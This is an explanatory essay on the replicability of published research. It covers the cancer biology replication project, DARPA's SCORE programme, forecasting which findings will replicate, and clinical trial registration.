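An experiment can measure several things, such as tumour size and how long the mouse survives, so the 50 experiments yielded 158 effects to compare with the originals. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, used seven criteria to compare them. The table covers the effects that the original papers reported in numbers, and separates positive effects from null effects, where the original authors had concluded that a treatment made no meaningful difference.

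| Criterion | Positive effects | Null effects |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 80 of 101 (79%) | – |
| Significant in the original direction (for null effects, again not significant) | 42 of 97 (43%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Original effect size inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 17 of 97 (18%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Replication effect size inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 42 of 97 (43%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
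| Replication effect size inside the original's 95% prediction interval | 56 of 97 (58%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Replication effect at least as large as the original | 3 of 97 (3%) | – |
| Significant when combined with the original data (for null effects, not significant) | 60 of 97 (62%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

A prediction interval is the range in which a new study's estimate should fall 95% of the time if both studies measure the same effect. This test is easy to pass when the original study was small, because an imprecise first estimate is compatible with almost any second one. Matching the original's direction is easier still, since chance alone would produce a match 50% of the time. When direction and relative size are left out, 40% of the positive effects met at least three of the remaining five criteria. If the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 87% of the replications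 should have been significant in the same direction, twice the share that were.

The effects also shrank. Errington, Mathur and colleagues found that the median positive effect fell 85%, from 2.96 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results vary) to 0.43. As in psychology, some of the failed replications may therefore have missed weak but real effects, because a replication with 80% power to detect the original effect has only about a 6% chance of detecting one that is 85% smaller. Even so, a drug developer who had relied on the published effect would have been badly misled.

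By the significance criterion, only 3 of 25 positive effects in animals (12%) replicated, compared with 39 of 72 (54%) in experiments without animals. Effects shrank by similar proportions in both groups, but the original effects in animals were smaller, so they were harder to detect in a replication. Companies often rely on animal results when deciding whether to test a drug on patients. Yet none of the 15 original animal experiments reported blinding, which keeps researchers from knowing which animals received the treatment, and only one reported assigning animals at random.

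Success did not depend reliably on whether the original authors had shared materials or how well they had answered questions. This weakens the objection that failures came from poor copying, although a sample of this size could easily miss a modest influence. A harder problem is that 143 of the 193 experiments never produced a result. The success rate would look too high if authors with shaky findings had been the least willing to help, and too low if sound but difficult experiments had dropped out most often. The team also registered each replication in advance but, contrary to the project's own principle, chose the analyses for the overall summary after seeing the data. Reporting all seven criteria reduces this problem because readers can see the least flattering result beside the most flattering.

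### What a wrong finding costs

Errington, Denis and colleagues suggest that $53,000 may be small compared with what other researchers lose by building on a false claim. The best-known estimate of waste comes from Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe (2015), in *The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research*, who concluded that more than half of preclinical research is irreproducible and that the United States spends about $28 billion a year on it. They took the failure rate from earlier studies, when evidence was thin, as the Bayer and Amgen reports show. The $28 billion covers only the irreproducible studies themselves, not what others spend following them up, and it treats a study that fails as worthless even if some of its results hold. *Reproducible image handling and analysis* traces about $7 billion of the estimate to data analysis and reporting, where rerunning the original analysis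 might expose some of the errors far more cheaply than a new experiment would.

Follow-on costs are clearer in single cases. The ALS Therapy Development Institute, which works on a fatal nerve disease, tested more than 100 potential drugs that earlier research had reported to slow the disease in the same type of mouse. None worked. Eight of them had also failed in clinical trials, which, according to Errington, Mathur and colleagues, cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of participants. Suppose there is an even chance that a paper's finding is false and that a replication would reveal it. At $52,574, the replication pays for itself if it would then prevent more than about $105,000 of further work, a small part of the cost of such trials.

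That calculation assumes that people act on the replication and that it arrives before they spend the money, which is doubtful when it takes nearly four years. A replication can also be wrong. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine that picks out treatments worth testing on patients. They conclude that it recommends many irreproducible findings, but also that nobody has measured how well it performs when effects are real. If a company drops an effective drug after one failed replication, both the company and its patients lose. Replication also cannot prevent every failed trial, because a result that replicates perfectly in mice may still fail in people. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* notes that about 90% of drugs that enter clinical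 development never win approval.

For these reasons, the case for replication is strongest for the few findings that are about to attract large investments. Errington, Denis and colleagues similarly propose concentrating replication funding on research that is already having a large influence. A peer reviewer of their paper objected that scientists may not treat a failed replication as a reason to doubt the original.

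### Who pays

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private funder, paid for the cancer project. The Center for Open Science's *Reproducibility Project* page lists its grant as $1.3 million, less than the laboratory work alone eventually cost. Public funders made only occasional efforts to support replication. The Dutch research council NWO launched a grant programme for replications in 2016, and the US National Science Foundation invited proposals that year. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has set aside part of some programmes' budgets for independent verification.

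The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, plans to support more replication. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, told The New York Times (2026) that replication was not working well and that, starting in 2026, the agency would identify key ideas in different fields and award grants to replicate them. He said it would also provide tools for sharing data and code, and was developing a journal where researchers could get credit for publishing replications. At the cancer project's prices, $10 million would pay for replication attempts on about 190 papers, before administrative costs, and some of those attempts would produce no result.

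Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the NIH's institutes and a critic of Bhattacharya, called the plans "painfully naïve". He argued that they would work only if the government made expensive, long-term commitments, and that a new place to publish replications would not by itself make universities value them in hiring and tenure decisions.

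## SCORE: 3,900 social science papers and three kinds of check

DARPA also funded the broadest evidence so far on how well published social science stands up to checking, through a programme called Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE). In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust* (2026), Brian Nosek said that the goal was to see whether researchers could create automated indicators of credibility. To evaluate these indicators, the programme needed a large set of claims that people had tested. SCORE began in 2019 and involved 865 researchers, and the Center for Open Science coordinated the sampling, reproductions and replications. In April 2026 *Nature* published three papers from the programme, one on each kind of check.

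### From 3,900 papers to 164

The organisers used informal nominations to pick 62 well-regarded journals that published plenty of quantitative work. The journals cover six broad fields, with finance counted under economics, for example, and criminology under sociology. According to *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), the organisers then aimed to draw five papers per journal for each year from 2009 to 2018. A trained coder kept a paper if a statistically significant test on human data supported a claim in its abstract, and otherwise drew another from the same journal and year. This gave 3,000 papers, and a second phase brought the total to 3,900.

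The organisers made 1,500 of these papers eligible for replication, 600 chosen at random from the first phase and all 900 from the second. This sample represented the journals well, but each paper then needed a team with the right skills, money and interest, so selection was no longer random. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, or 11% of those eligible.

| Field | Eligible papers | Papers replicated | Success rate | Median correlation, original | Median correlation, replication |
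|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 294 | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 255 | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 172 | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 212 | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 369 | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 198 | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| All | 1,500 | 164 | 49.3% | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Psychology made up a quarter of the eligible papers but over a third of the completed replications, probably because many of its experiments are cheap to repeat. Nobody knows whether the papers that weren't replicated would have done better or worse. Teams replicated 23% of the eligible papers from the first phase and under 3% from the second, yet the success rates were 49.5% and 48.0%. This is mildly reassuring, because the rates should differ if studies that are easy to repeat succeed much more or less often than hard ones. However,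 25 papers from the second phase are too few to be sure.

### Reproduction: the same data and the same analysis

Reproduction ought to be the easiest check because it needs no new participants, but it does need the original data. For each of 600 papers, Miske and colleagues searched the article, the journal's website, online repositories and the authors' pages, and then emailed the corresponding author. They found shared data for only 144 papers (24%). For another 38, they could obtain the underlying sources, such as census files, and rebuild the dataset. Analysts tested 143 of these 182 papers.

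The SCORE team called a result precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the published one, and approximately reproduced if the numbers came within 15% and any p-value within 0.05. Of the papers, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. The tolerance for p-values is loose, since a published p of 0.04 could come out as 0.07 and still count as approximately reproduced. When several analysts had tried the same claim, the team also applied rules that favoured success.

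Whether a paper's results could be reproduced depended heavily on what its authors had shared. The Center for Open Science reports that with both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset, the rates were 38% and 11%. These low rates are poor evidence of mistakes in the original papers, because an analyst rebuilding a dataset has to guess at many small decisions that the paper leaves out, such as how the authors treated households that had moved.

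Analysts confirmed almost three quarters of the papers they could test, but only 17.5% of all 600. The first figure is a better guide to how often authors report their numbers correctly, while the second shows how often an outsider could verify them with reasonable effort. Most of the untested papers may be accurate, as Miske and colleagues point out, but a reader has no way to tell.

Analysts registered their criteria for success before they began. In the first half of the programme, those working without the original code also had to register an analysis plan and have it peer reviewed. The organisers later dropped this requirement and asked them to report on their work afterwards instead.

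Journal rules seem to affect data sharing. Data were available for about 16% of papers in journals with no sharing policy, and for about two thirds of those in journals that required both data and code. The comparison was exploratory, and the journals with strict rules were mostly in economics and political science, where researchers may share more readily anyway. A successful reproduction also doesn't rule out errors in the data. If someone mislabelled the treatment group when entering the data, every analyst who reruns the code will get the same wrong answer.

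### Robustness: the same data and other analysts

For the second check, the organisers gave new analysts the data from 100 papers and asked them to test one claim from each in whatever way they thought best. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses, according to the Max Planck Institute's news item *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*. At least five people worked independently on each paper, and other researchers judged whether their statistical methods were appropriate.

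*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) measures agreement in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original result. To come that close in a trial where blood pressure had a standard deviation of 15 points, two analysts would have to agree to within 0.75 points. With a tolerance of 0.20, 57% agreed. In their conclusions, 74% of the reanalyses supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% pointed the opposite way. This 74% is a share of reanalyses and is unrelated to the similar share of papers that reproduced approximately.

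A quarter of competent analysts thus failed to find the claimed result in the paper's own data. This could happen even if the original authors hadn't gone looking for a significant result. SCORE drew its claims from significant results, so any change in the analysis that altered the conclusion could only weaken the claim. If a result has a p-value of 0.04, several reasonable alternative analyses will probably give p-values above 0.05. The same pattern would appear if the authors had tried many analyses and kept the best one, and the robustness check can't distinguish the two cases.

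The result also points to a limit of registration. An author who registers one analysis and sticks to it still reports only one of the analyses that a sensible researcher could have chosen, so readers can't tell from the plan how much the answer would have changed if someone else had written it.

### Replication: new data

The replication teams had to design a good-faith test of the original claim. They could copy the old procedure or adapt it to a new setting. An editor sent each plan to independent referees and, if they agreed, to at least one of the original authors. The team then registered the plan before doing the research. The teams collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors had not used, such as a survey from different years.

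*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Tyner and colleagues, reports two replication rates. Of 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) were significant again with the same pattern. When each paper counts equally, however many claims it contributed, the rate is 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). The second rate is safer to quote because some papers contributed many claims, and claims from the same paper tend to replicate or fail together. Psychology's rate of 49% is higher than the 36% found by the 2015 project, but the two projects drew on different journals and years. Differences among the six fields were no larger than chance could produce.

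Another 40.4% of papers showed no significant effect when replicated, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. If an effect did not exist, about 2.5% of replications would be significant in the wrong direction by chance, so some of these reversals probably reflect something real, perhaps a difference between two populations or a flaw in one of the studies.

The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications, so the typical finding went from explaining about 6% of the variation in an outcome to about 1%. The drop was largest in replications with new data, from 0.28 to 0.11. In replications with existing data, where the original correlations were smaller, the median went from 0.13 to 0.10.

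The median replication had 99.6% power to detect the original effect. But the median replication sample was 545, and a study of that size has about a one in three chance of missing a true correlation of 0.10. As in psychology and cancer biology, some of the failed replications therefore probably missed real effects that were weaker than the original studies reported.

### Thirteen ways to count a success

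Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the measure. Several of the measures use a Bayes factor, a ratio of how well the data fit one hypothesis compared with another.

| Measure | What counts as success | Papers that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | Original and replication data together give a significant effect | 75% |
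| Small telescopes | Replication effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% |
| Bayesian meta-analysis | The two studies together give at least moderate evidence of an effect | 59% |
| Prediction interval | Replication effect falls in the range expected from the original, allowing for error in both studies | 51% |
| Subjective interpretation | Replication team or coordinators judge that the finding replicated | 51% |
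| Replication Bayes factor | Replication data fit the original effect better than no effect | 50% |
| Significance and pattern | Replication is significant with the same pattern | 49% |
| Sceptical p-value | Replication contradicts a sceptic whose doubts were just strong enough to resist the original result | 49% |
| Correspondence test | The two effects are equivalent or differ only trivially | 45% |
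| Sum of p-values | The two p-values add up to less than 0.07 | 42% |
| Original confidence interval | Replication effect falls inside the original's 95% interval | 39% |
| Bayes factor | Replication alone gives strong evidence of an effect | 35% |
| Replication confidence interval | Original effect falls inside the replication's 95% interval | 29% |

The measures can disagree because they test different things, as an invented pair of studies shows. Suppose an original study found a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people and the replication found 0.10 among 545. These are the median values for the papers where the team could calculate a correlation. The replication is significant (p = 0.02), so it succeeds by the most common measure. Pooling the two studies gives a correlation of about 0.14 and a tiny p-value, so the pair also passes the meta-analysis. But the pair fails the test of whether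 the original correlation lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 0.02 to 0.18.

Now suppose the replication had found a correlation of only 0.05. On its own, this is far from significant (p = 0.24). Pooled with the original study, the correlation is 0.11 and p = 0.004, which counts as a success only because the original result is included. Every original in the sample was a positive result, so a pooled measure starts with half of its evidence in favour of the claim.

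Measures that require the effect sizes to match are harsh for a different reason. Checking whether the original effect falls inside the replication's interval ignores the error in the original estimate. With samples of 206 and 545, the original effect would fall inside only about 69% of the time even if both studies measured the same effect and nobody had selected the results. Even against that 69%, the observed 29% is very low. The measure also counts a replication as a failure if its effect is much larger than the original, which few people would call a failure.

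The replication teams' own judgements add little to the list, because they followed statistical significance almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). Tyner and colleagues decline to name a best measure. Significance in a large new sample is a sensible choice for someone who wants to know whether an effect exists at all, but someone planning a policy around the size of the effect should look at the measures near the bottom of the table.

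### Why the second result is usually smaller

In four papers out of five, the replication found a smaller effect than the original. This is partly due to regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Many published estimates reached statistical significance partly because chance error inflated them, and a new study would not be expected to repeat that error.

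If the true correlation is 0.10 and many teams each study 206 people, about 30% of the teams will get a significant result in the right direction, and their average correlation will be about 0.18. Selecting only these results would therefore nearly double the apparent effect, even without p-hacking, but would not raise it to the 0.25 that SCORE found in the original papers.

SCORE did some of this selecting itself, because it replicated only positive results. But nearly 90% of the claims in its papers were already significant, so its rule can't have changed the sample much, and most of the selection must have happened before publication. Regression to the mean here is largely a result of publication bias, though it is sometimes offered as an innocent explanation for shrinking effects.

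### Passing one check says little about the next

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, by Abatayo and 85 co-authors, combined the checks and produced the programme's most awkward finding for its sponsor. According to the Center for Open Science, the measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to one another, and broadly applicable shortcuts to judging a finding are unlikely to exist.

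This makes sense, because a fluke can reproduce perfectly and a paper about a real effect can contain a copying error. A journal that reruns authors' code before publication will catch the copying error but not the fluke, and a university that used reproducibility as an easier substitute for replicability would often reward the wrong papers. Some of the weakness may be statistical, however, because noise in each check makes the relation between them look weaker than it is. The estimates are also less precise because few papers went through every check.

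DARPA wanted automated indicators, but none of the three machine methods was consistently effective, while people forecast the replication results with reasonable accuracy.

### Overconfidence, and a check that comes 8 to 17 years late

Tyner and colleagues do not see a replication rate of one half as a scandal, writing that "the problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence". In their view, the harm comes when readers take publication as proof. Nobody knows the ideal replication rate. Researchers exploring unlikely ideas should expect many false leads and an occasional large reward, whereas findings that guide policy ought to replicate much more often. Tyner and colleagues add that whether any one study replicated matters little in the long run, because evidence accumulates and explanations improve.

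The first part of this argument is persuasive. Based on SCORE, a reader who knows nothing else about a positive claim from one of these journals should expect about an even chance that a large replication would be significant in the same direction. The second part depends on the evidence actually accumulating. One wrong paper does little lasting harm when many teams study the same question, but whether a study would replicate matters a great deal when it is the only one and a ministry or a company wants to act on it this year.

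SCORE published its results in April 2026 on papers from 2009 to 2018, so its checks came 8 to 17 years after the claims. The programme took about seven of those years, and the replication paper spent 13 months between submission and publication. Miske and colleagues found that the share of the 62 journals that required authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% by mid-2025, and the share that checked reproducibility before publication rose from 3% to 19%. Newer papers may therefore do better on these checks than the ones SCORE tested. Finding out would require repeating the exercise on papers published since 2018, and a second programme that began now and took as long would report in 2033.

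## Predicting which findings will replicate

A forecast can be ready within weeks, while SCORE's checks came years after publication. If forecasts were accurate, a funder could use them to choose which findings to replicate first, and a reader could use them to judge a finding that nobody has retested. DARPA funded SCORE partly in the hope of getting such forecasts.

### Asking people

SCORE tried two ways of collecting forecasts from people. In one, repliCATS, Fiona Fidler's team at the University of Melbourne used structured group judgement. Each member of a group read a claim and estimated the probability that it would replicate. The group then discussed its reasons, each member gave a second estimate, and a formula combined the estimates into one score. Discussion lets one person point out a flaw that the others missed, and giving separate estimates means nobody has to agree with the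 most confident speaker. The dataset *repliCATS-SCORE* covers 4,000 claims and 38 formulas for combining the estimates.

The other team, Replication Markets, asked people to bet in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if a claim replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks a claim has a 70% chance of replicating will buy at 50 cents, which pushes the price up. The final price therefore serves as the traders' joint estimate of the probability. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes rounds with a week of surveys followed by two weeks of trading.

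A prediction market needs bets that pay out, but SCORE expected to replicate only about 250 of its first 3,000 claims. Liu and colleagues worried that traders would guess which claims the programme was going to test and ignore the others. Trading was thin, with 218 active traders making 1,729 trades on 300 claims in the first round, or about six per claim. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) recorded an average of 95 trades per study in the first round of a market on 28 psychology studies, all of which had a replication under way or planned.

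Mody et al. compared both sets of SCORE forecasts with 37 replications in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. The markets typically classified 73% of the claims correctly (range 68% to 76%), and repliCATS classified 68% correctly (range 59% to 78%). The Center for Open Science quoted the best results, 76% and 78%, in its press release but swapped the two methods' figures. These results differ by only one study, with 28 of 37 claims classified correctly by the markets and 29 by repliCATS.

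The typical figures are a better guide than the best ones, because picking the most successful version of a forecast after the outcomes are known is a form of the selection that inflates published effects. Even the 73% is uncertain, since a method with a true accuracy anywhere from about 57% to 85% could plausibly score 73% on 37 claims.

Other studies found similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that markets correctly predicted 73% of 104 earlier replications. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, asked groups to judge research released quickly during the pandemic, then ran replications of 29 of the claims. Experienced participants classified 61% correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic. The traders in Chandrashekar and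 colleagues' study expected 70% of the 28 findings to replicate, but only 57% did. In pooled data from earlier markets, traders overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points.

### Asking machines

Human forecasts take many people weeks, so a program that did as well would be far more useful. Before SCORE reported, several teams thought they had built one. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a model on 131 past replications, using features such as the sample size, the effect size and whether the claim concerned a single variable or an interaction between two. It classified 70% of the studies correctly, and 71% in a further test with preregistered predictions. Always predicting failure would have scored 57% on the original set, so the model did better, but not by a huge margin.

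Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, used the wording of papers, without their numbers, to predict whether findings would replicate. Their program learned which words tend to appear near one another in two million scientific abstracts, then looked for patterns in the full text of 96 psychology papers, about 60% of which had failed to replicate. On other papers whose findings had been retested, it was right 65% to 78% of the time, which the team described as comparable to prediction markets. Uzzi suggested in Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020) that authors' unconscious doubts might show in their writing. He also acknowledged that nobody could tell which patterns the program relied on.

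The same group later used a model trained on 388 replicated studies to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicate entries in the training data, which meant the model may have been tested on papers it had already seen. When they rebuilt the model, its accuracy was 63%, compared with the published 68%. It rose to 70% after they removed the duplicates and retuned the model, so the duplicates did not explain its accuracy. The model's scores also correlated with features of style, such as the number of nouns. If careful researchers in 2010 wrote differently from careless ones, a model could do well on papers from that period without detecting anything about the research.

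SCORE's three machine methods did worse. They were MACROSCORE, A+ and Synthetic Markets, which simulated a prediction market with software bots placing the bets. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' scores matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The teams had only a limited set of replication outcomes, so they had designed the systems to predict what human experts would say. This probably explains part of the failure, since the systems copied human forecasters imperfectly, and those forecasters were wrong about 30% of the time. SCORE's claims also came from many fields, whereas the earlier models had learned mostly from psychology and laboratory economics.

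### How to score a forecast

The percentage of correct answers is a crude measure because it treats a forecast of 51% and a forecast of 99% as the same answer. The Brier score takes the stated probability into account. Count the outcome as 1 if a claim replicates and 0 if it fails, subtract it from the forecast, square the difference, and average over all the claims:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (forecast − outcome)².

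The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it fails, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 without reading any papers. Picking numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 does worse, averaging about 0.33.

Suppose a forecaster sorts ten claims into five that are likely to replicate and five that are unlikely to. Three of the likely claims replicate, and so do two of the unlikely ones. The sorting was slightly useful, and the forecaster's score depends on how confident they were in it.

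| Forecast for the likely claims | Forecast for the unlikely claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The score therefore rewards resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the claims that replicate, and calibration, which means, for example, that about 60% of the claims given a probability of 0.6 replicate. The forecaster in the last row has the same resolution as the one above but is badly calibrated, and scores no better than random numbers would.

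A formula can match the markets on this measure. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) uses test statistics from a field's published studies to estimate how large true effects tend to be, then calculates how likely a finding with a given p-value is to be significant again. In experimental economics, a result with p = 0.05 has only a 25% chance in a replication of the same size, and it would need a p-value below 0.00006 to reach 80%. Adjusted for the larger samples the replicators used, the formula scored 0.216 on 70 replicated studies, against 0.220 for prediction markets. The gap is tiny, and the markets did better in one of the three sets of studies. Even so, the traders could read the papers and did no better overall than a formula that uses little more than the p-value, so most of what they knew was probably in the p-value too.

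### A public challenge in three rounds

In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited teams to build automated forecasters, using language models or any other method, and tested them on claims whose replication results were not yet public. Teams therefore had to commit to their scores in advance, much as researchers do when they preregister a prediction. They received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training and, for each new claim, the text of the result, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). One claim was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time.

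| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate of the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points apart | 78% and 33% | 61% and 29% |

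In the first round, every team predicted better than random numbers but worse than a constant answer of 50%, which scores 0.25. Teams then received the outcomes for those 132 claims as extra training data, and in the second round the best model from every team beat 0.25. A preprint on the first two rounds, also titled *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. This is progress, but the new claims came from the same programme as the claims the teams had just studied.

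The Center for Open Science also said that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable answer to the shortage of people to evaluate research. This target is fairly modest, since a forecaster could score about 0.20 by giving every claim either a 72% or a 28% chance of replicating and being right 72% of the time.

The third round was a harder test because its claims came from another project. The Replicability Project: Health Behavior repeats studies published between 2015 and 2024, in areas such as public health. The Center for Open Science asks the project's teams to register their plans, have other researchers review them, and aim for 90% power to detect the original effect. It currently supports replications that use existing data, such as public health surveys, and pays $750 for each one completed. Teams must report by 1 December 2026, and the Center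 plans to release all the outcomes that month. The only public result so far is that 46% of the 41 claims in the challenge replicated. That figure could change considerably, because it covers only the claims from a test set of 46 whose replications had finished.

### Why calibration slipped

In the third round, the models still ranked the stronger claims above the weaker ones, but their probabilities were less accurate. The claims they rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than forecast. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had become used to the higher replication rates of the first two rounds in their training data. It also points to the change of project and the small number of claims.

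The first explanation can account for only a small part of the problem. If a forecaster's probabilities were all 9 points too high and otherwise perfectly calibrated, the Brier score would rise by 0.09², or about 0.008. That could raise a weak model's score above 0.25, but it is too small to explain the several relatively high scores in this round. Overconfidence about individual claims, as in the last row of the earlier example, raises the score far more.

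Chance could also have played a large part. A model that assigns every claim a probability of 70% or 30%, and is right 70% of the time, has an expected score of 0.21. With only 41 claims, it would still score worse than 0.25 about 8% of the time. The Center has promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's own machine methods, but it does not seem to have published one by early October.

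### Could a forecast replace a check?

Altmejd and colleagues point out that when a replication has 90% power, even a forecaster who knows the effect is real will be wrong about the result one time in ten. So a forecast that disagrees with a replication isn't necessarily a bad one.

The more serious limitation is that a forecast contains no new evidence about the claim. It is based on how often similar claims have held up, so a surprising but true finding from a small study would reasonably get a low score. AI agents that carry out replications, by contrast, can produce new evidence. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts are "more of a complement than substitute" to replications.

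Forecasts may already be useful, though, for deciding which findings to check first. The cancer project cost an average of $52,574 a paper. If a model could sort cancer findings as well as the second-round models sorted social science claims, two thirds of the bottom-rated findings would fail. Replicating one at that average cost would pay for itself if a failure prevented about $78,000 of further spending. For a top-rated finding, a failure would have to prevent about $239,000. A funder with money for only a few replications would start with the low-rated findings that others were about to spend heavily on. Forecasts save much less where a replication costs little, as with existing survey data.

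Nobody has shown that such a model exists for cancer biology, and building one would require many more replications in that field. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained their trading bots on 402 replications, of which 252 were in psychology, five in education and one in public administration. The models also learn from old papers. If researchers now use larger samples and register their plans, a p-value of 0.04 may mean something different than it did in 2010, and a model would learn this only after researchers had replicated enough of the newer papers. When the challenge moved to health research in its third round, the ranking of claims held up better than the probabilities did, which is a hint of what happens when a field changes.

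Authors would also respond to the scores. *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* argues that authors could easily change their wording to get a better score from a model that reads text, and would be most tempted to if funders used the scores to award grants. The harm depends on which features the model uses. Recruiting more participants to raise a score improves the study, but rewording the paper only makes the model less accurate. P-values fall in between, since an author can lower one with a bigger sample or by trying more analyses.

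Liu and colleagues note that if market prices determine which studies get replicated, traders may also manipulate prices so that studies they would profit from are chosen. To address this, the researchers propose a decision market, in which prices affect each study's chance of being chosen but a random draw makes the selection. Some randomness would also help machine forecasts. If funders replicated only low-scoring claims, nobody would discover which high-scoring claims were wrong, and later models could not learn from those failures.

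## Clinical trials: registration backed by journals and law

Replications and forecasts come after a claim is published. Medicine has the oldest large system for committing researchers to a plan beforehand. A clinical trial assigns patients to different treatments and compares what happens to them. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to consider a trial unless its researchers entered the plan in a public registry before the first patient joined. The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, is run by the US National Library of Medicine and held more than 316,000 trials by September 2019. A 2007 US law also requires the results of many trials to be posted there.

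### What a trial registers

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced the journals' registration rule in September 2004. Its 11 member journals included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Clinical Trial Registration*, the editors aimed to counter publication bias, and argued that trials that threatened somebody's financial interests were especially likely to stay hidden. Doctors usually change their practice because of many trials together, so missing trials distort their decisions. If every trial is registered at the start, outsiders at least know that it exists, even if its results never appear.

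The rule applied to trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register. Early trials that only test for toxicity or for how the body handles a drug were exempt. The editors could enforce the rule only by refusing to consider a paper, which is a serious threat to researchers who need to publish in a leading journal.

*Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) listed the 20 items that the editors would require, as agreed at a World Health Organization meeting. In the earlier example, the entry would name the blood pressure drug, the placebo and the funder, and give the kinds of patients who may take part, the planned number of patients and the expected start date. It would also give the primary outcome, which is the main result that the trial is designed to measure, and when it will be measured.

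The measurement time matters because a team that measured blood pressure after four, eight and twelve weeks could otherwise report whichever result looked best. Readers can use the planned number of patients to see whether the team stopped early or continued longer than intended, and the registration date to check whether the plan came before the first patient. However, none of the 20 items covers the statistical analysis, so a team can register everything the editors asked for and still decide afterwards how to handle patients who dropped out in the analysis.

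In May 2005, De Angelis and fellow journal editors complained that some drug companies had typed "investigational drug" in early registry entries where the drug's name should have been. They said they would treat such entries as inadequate.

### What the law adds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 covers most trials beyond the earliest phase that test FDA-regulated drugs, medical devices or biological products and have a connection to the United States. According to *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026), those responsible for a trial must submit tables showing how many patients took part, the primary and secondary outcomes, and any harmful events. The deadline is generally one year after the primary completion date, when the last patient has the final measurement for the primary outcome.

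| | Journal editors' rule | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Who commits? | Researchers who want to publish in a member journal | The trial's sponsor or, in some cases, an investigator |
| To what? | A public plan with 20 items | Registration and tables of results |
| By when? | Before the first patient joins | For results, within a year of the primary completion date |
| Who checks? | The editor who receives the paper | The FDA |
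| What follows a failed check? | The journal will not consider the paper | Warnings, then possible fines of more than $10,000 a day, loss of grants or prosecution |

The law took a decade to work as intended. Researchers disagreed about which trials it covered until the government published a detailed rule in 2016, and the first trials under that rule did not have to report results until January 2018.

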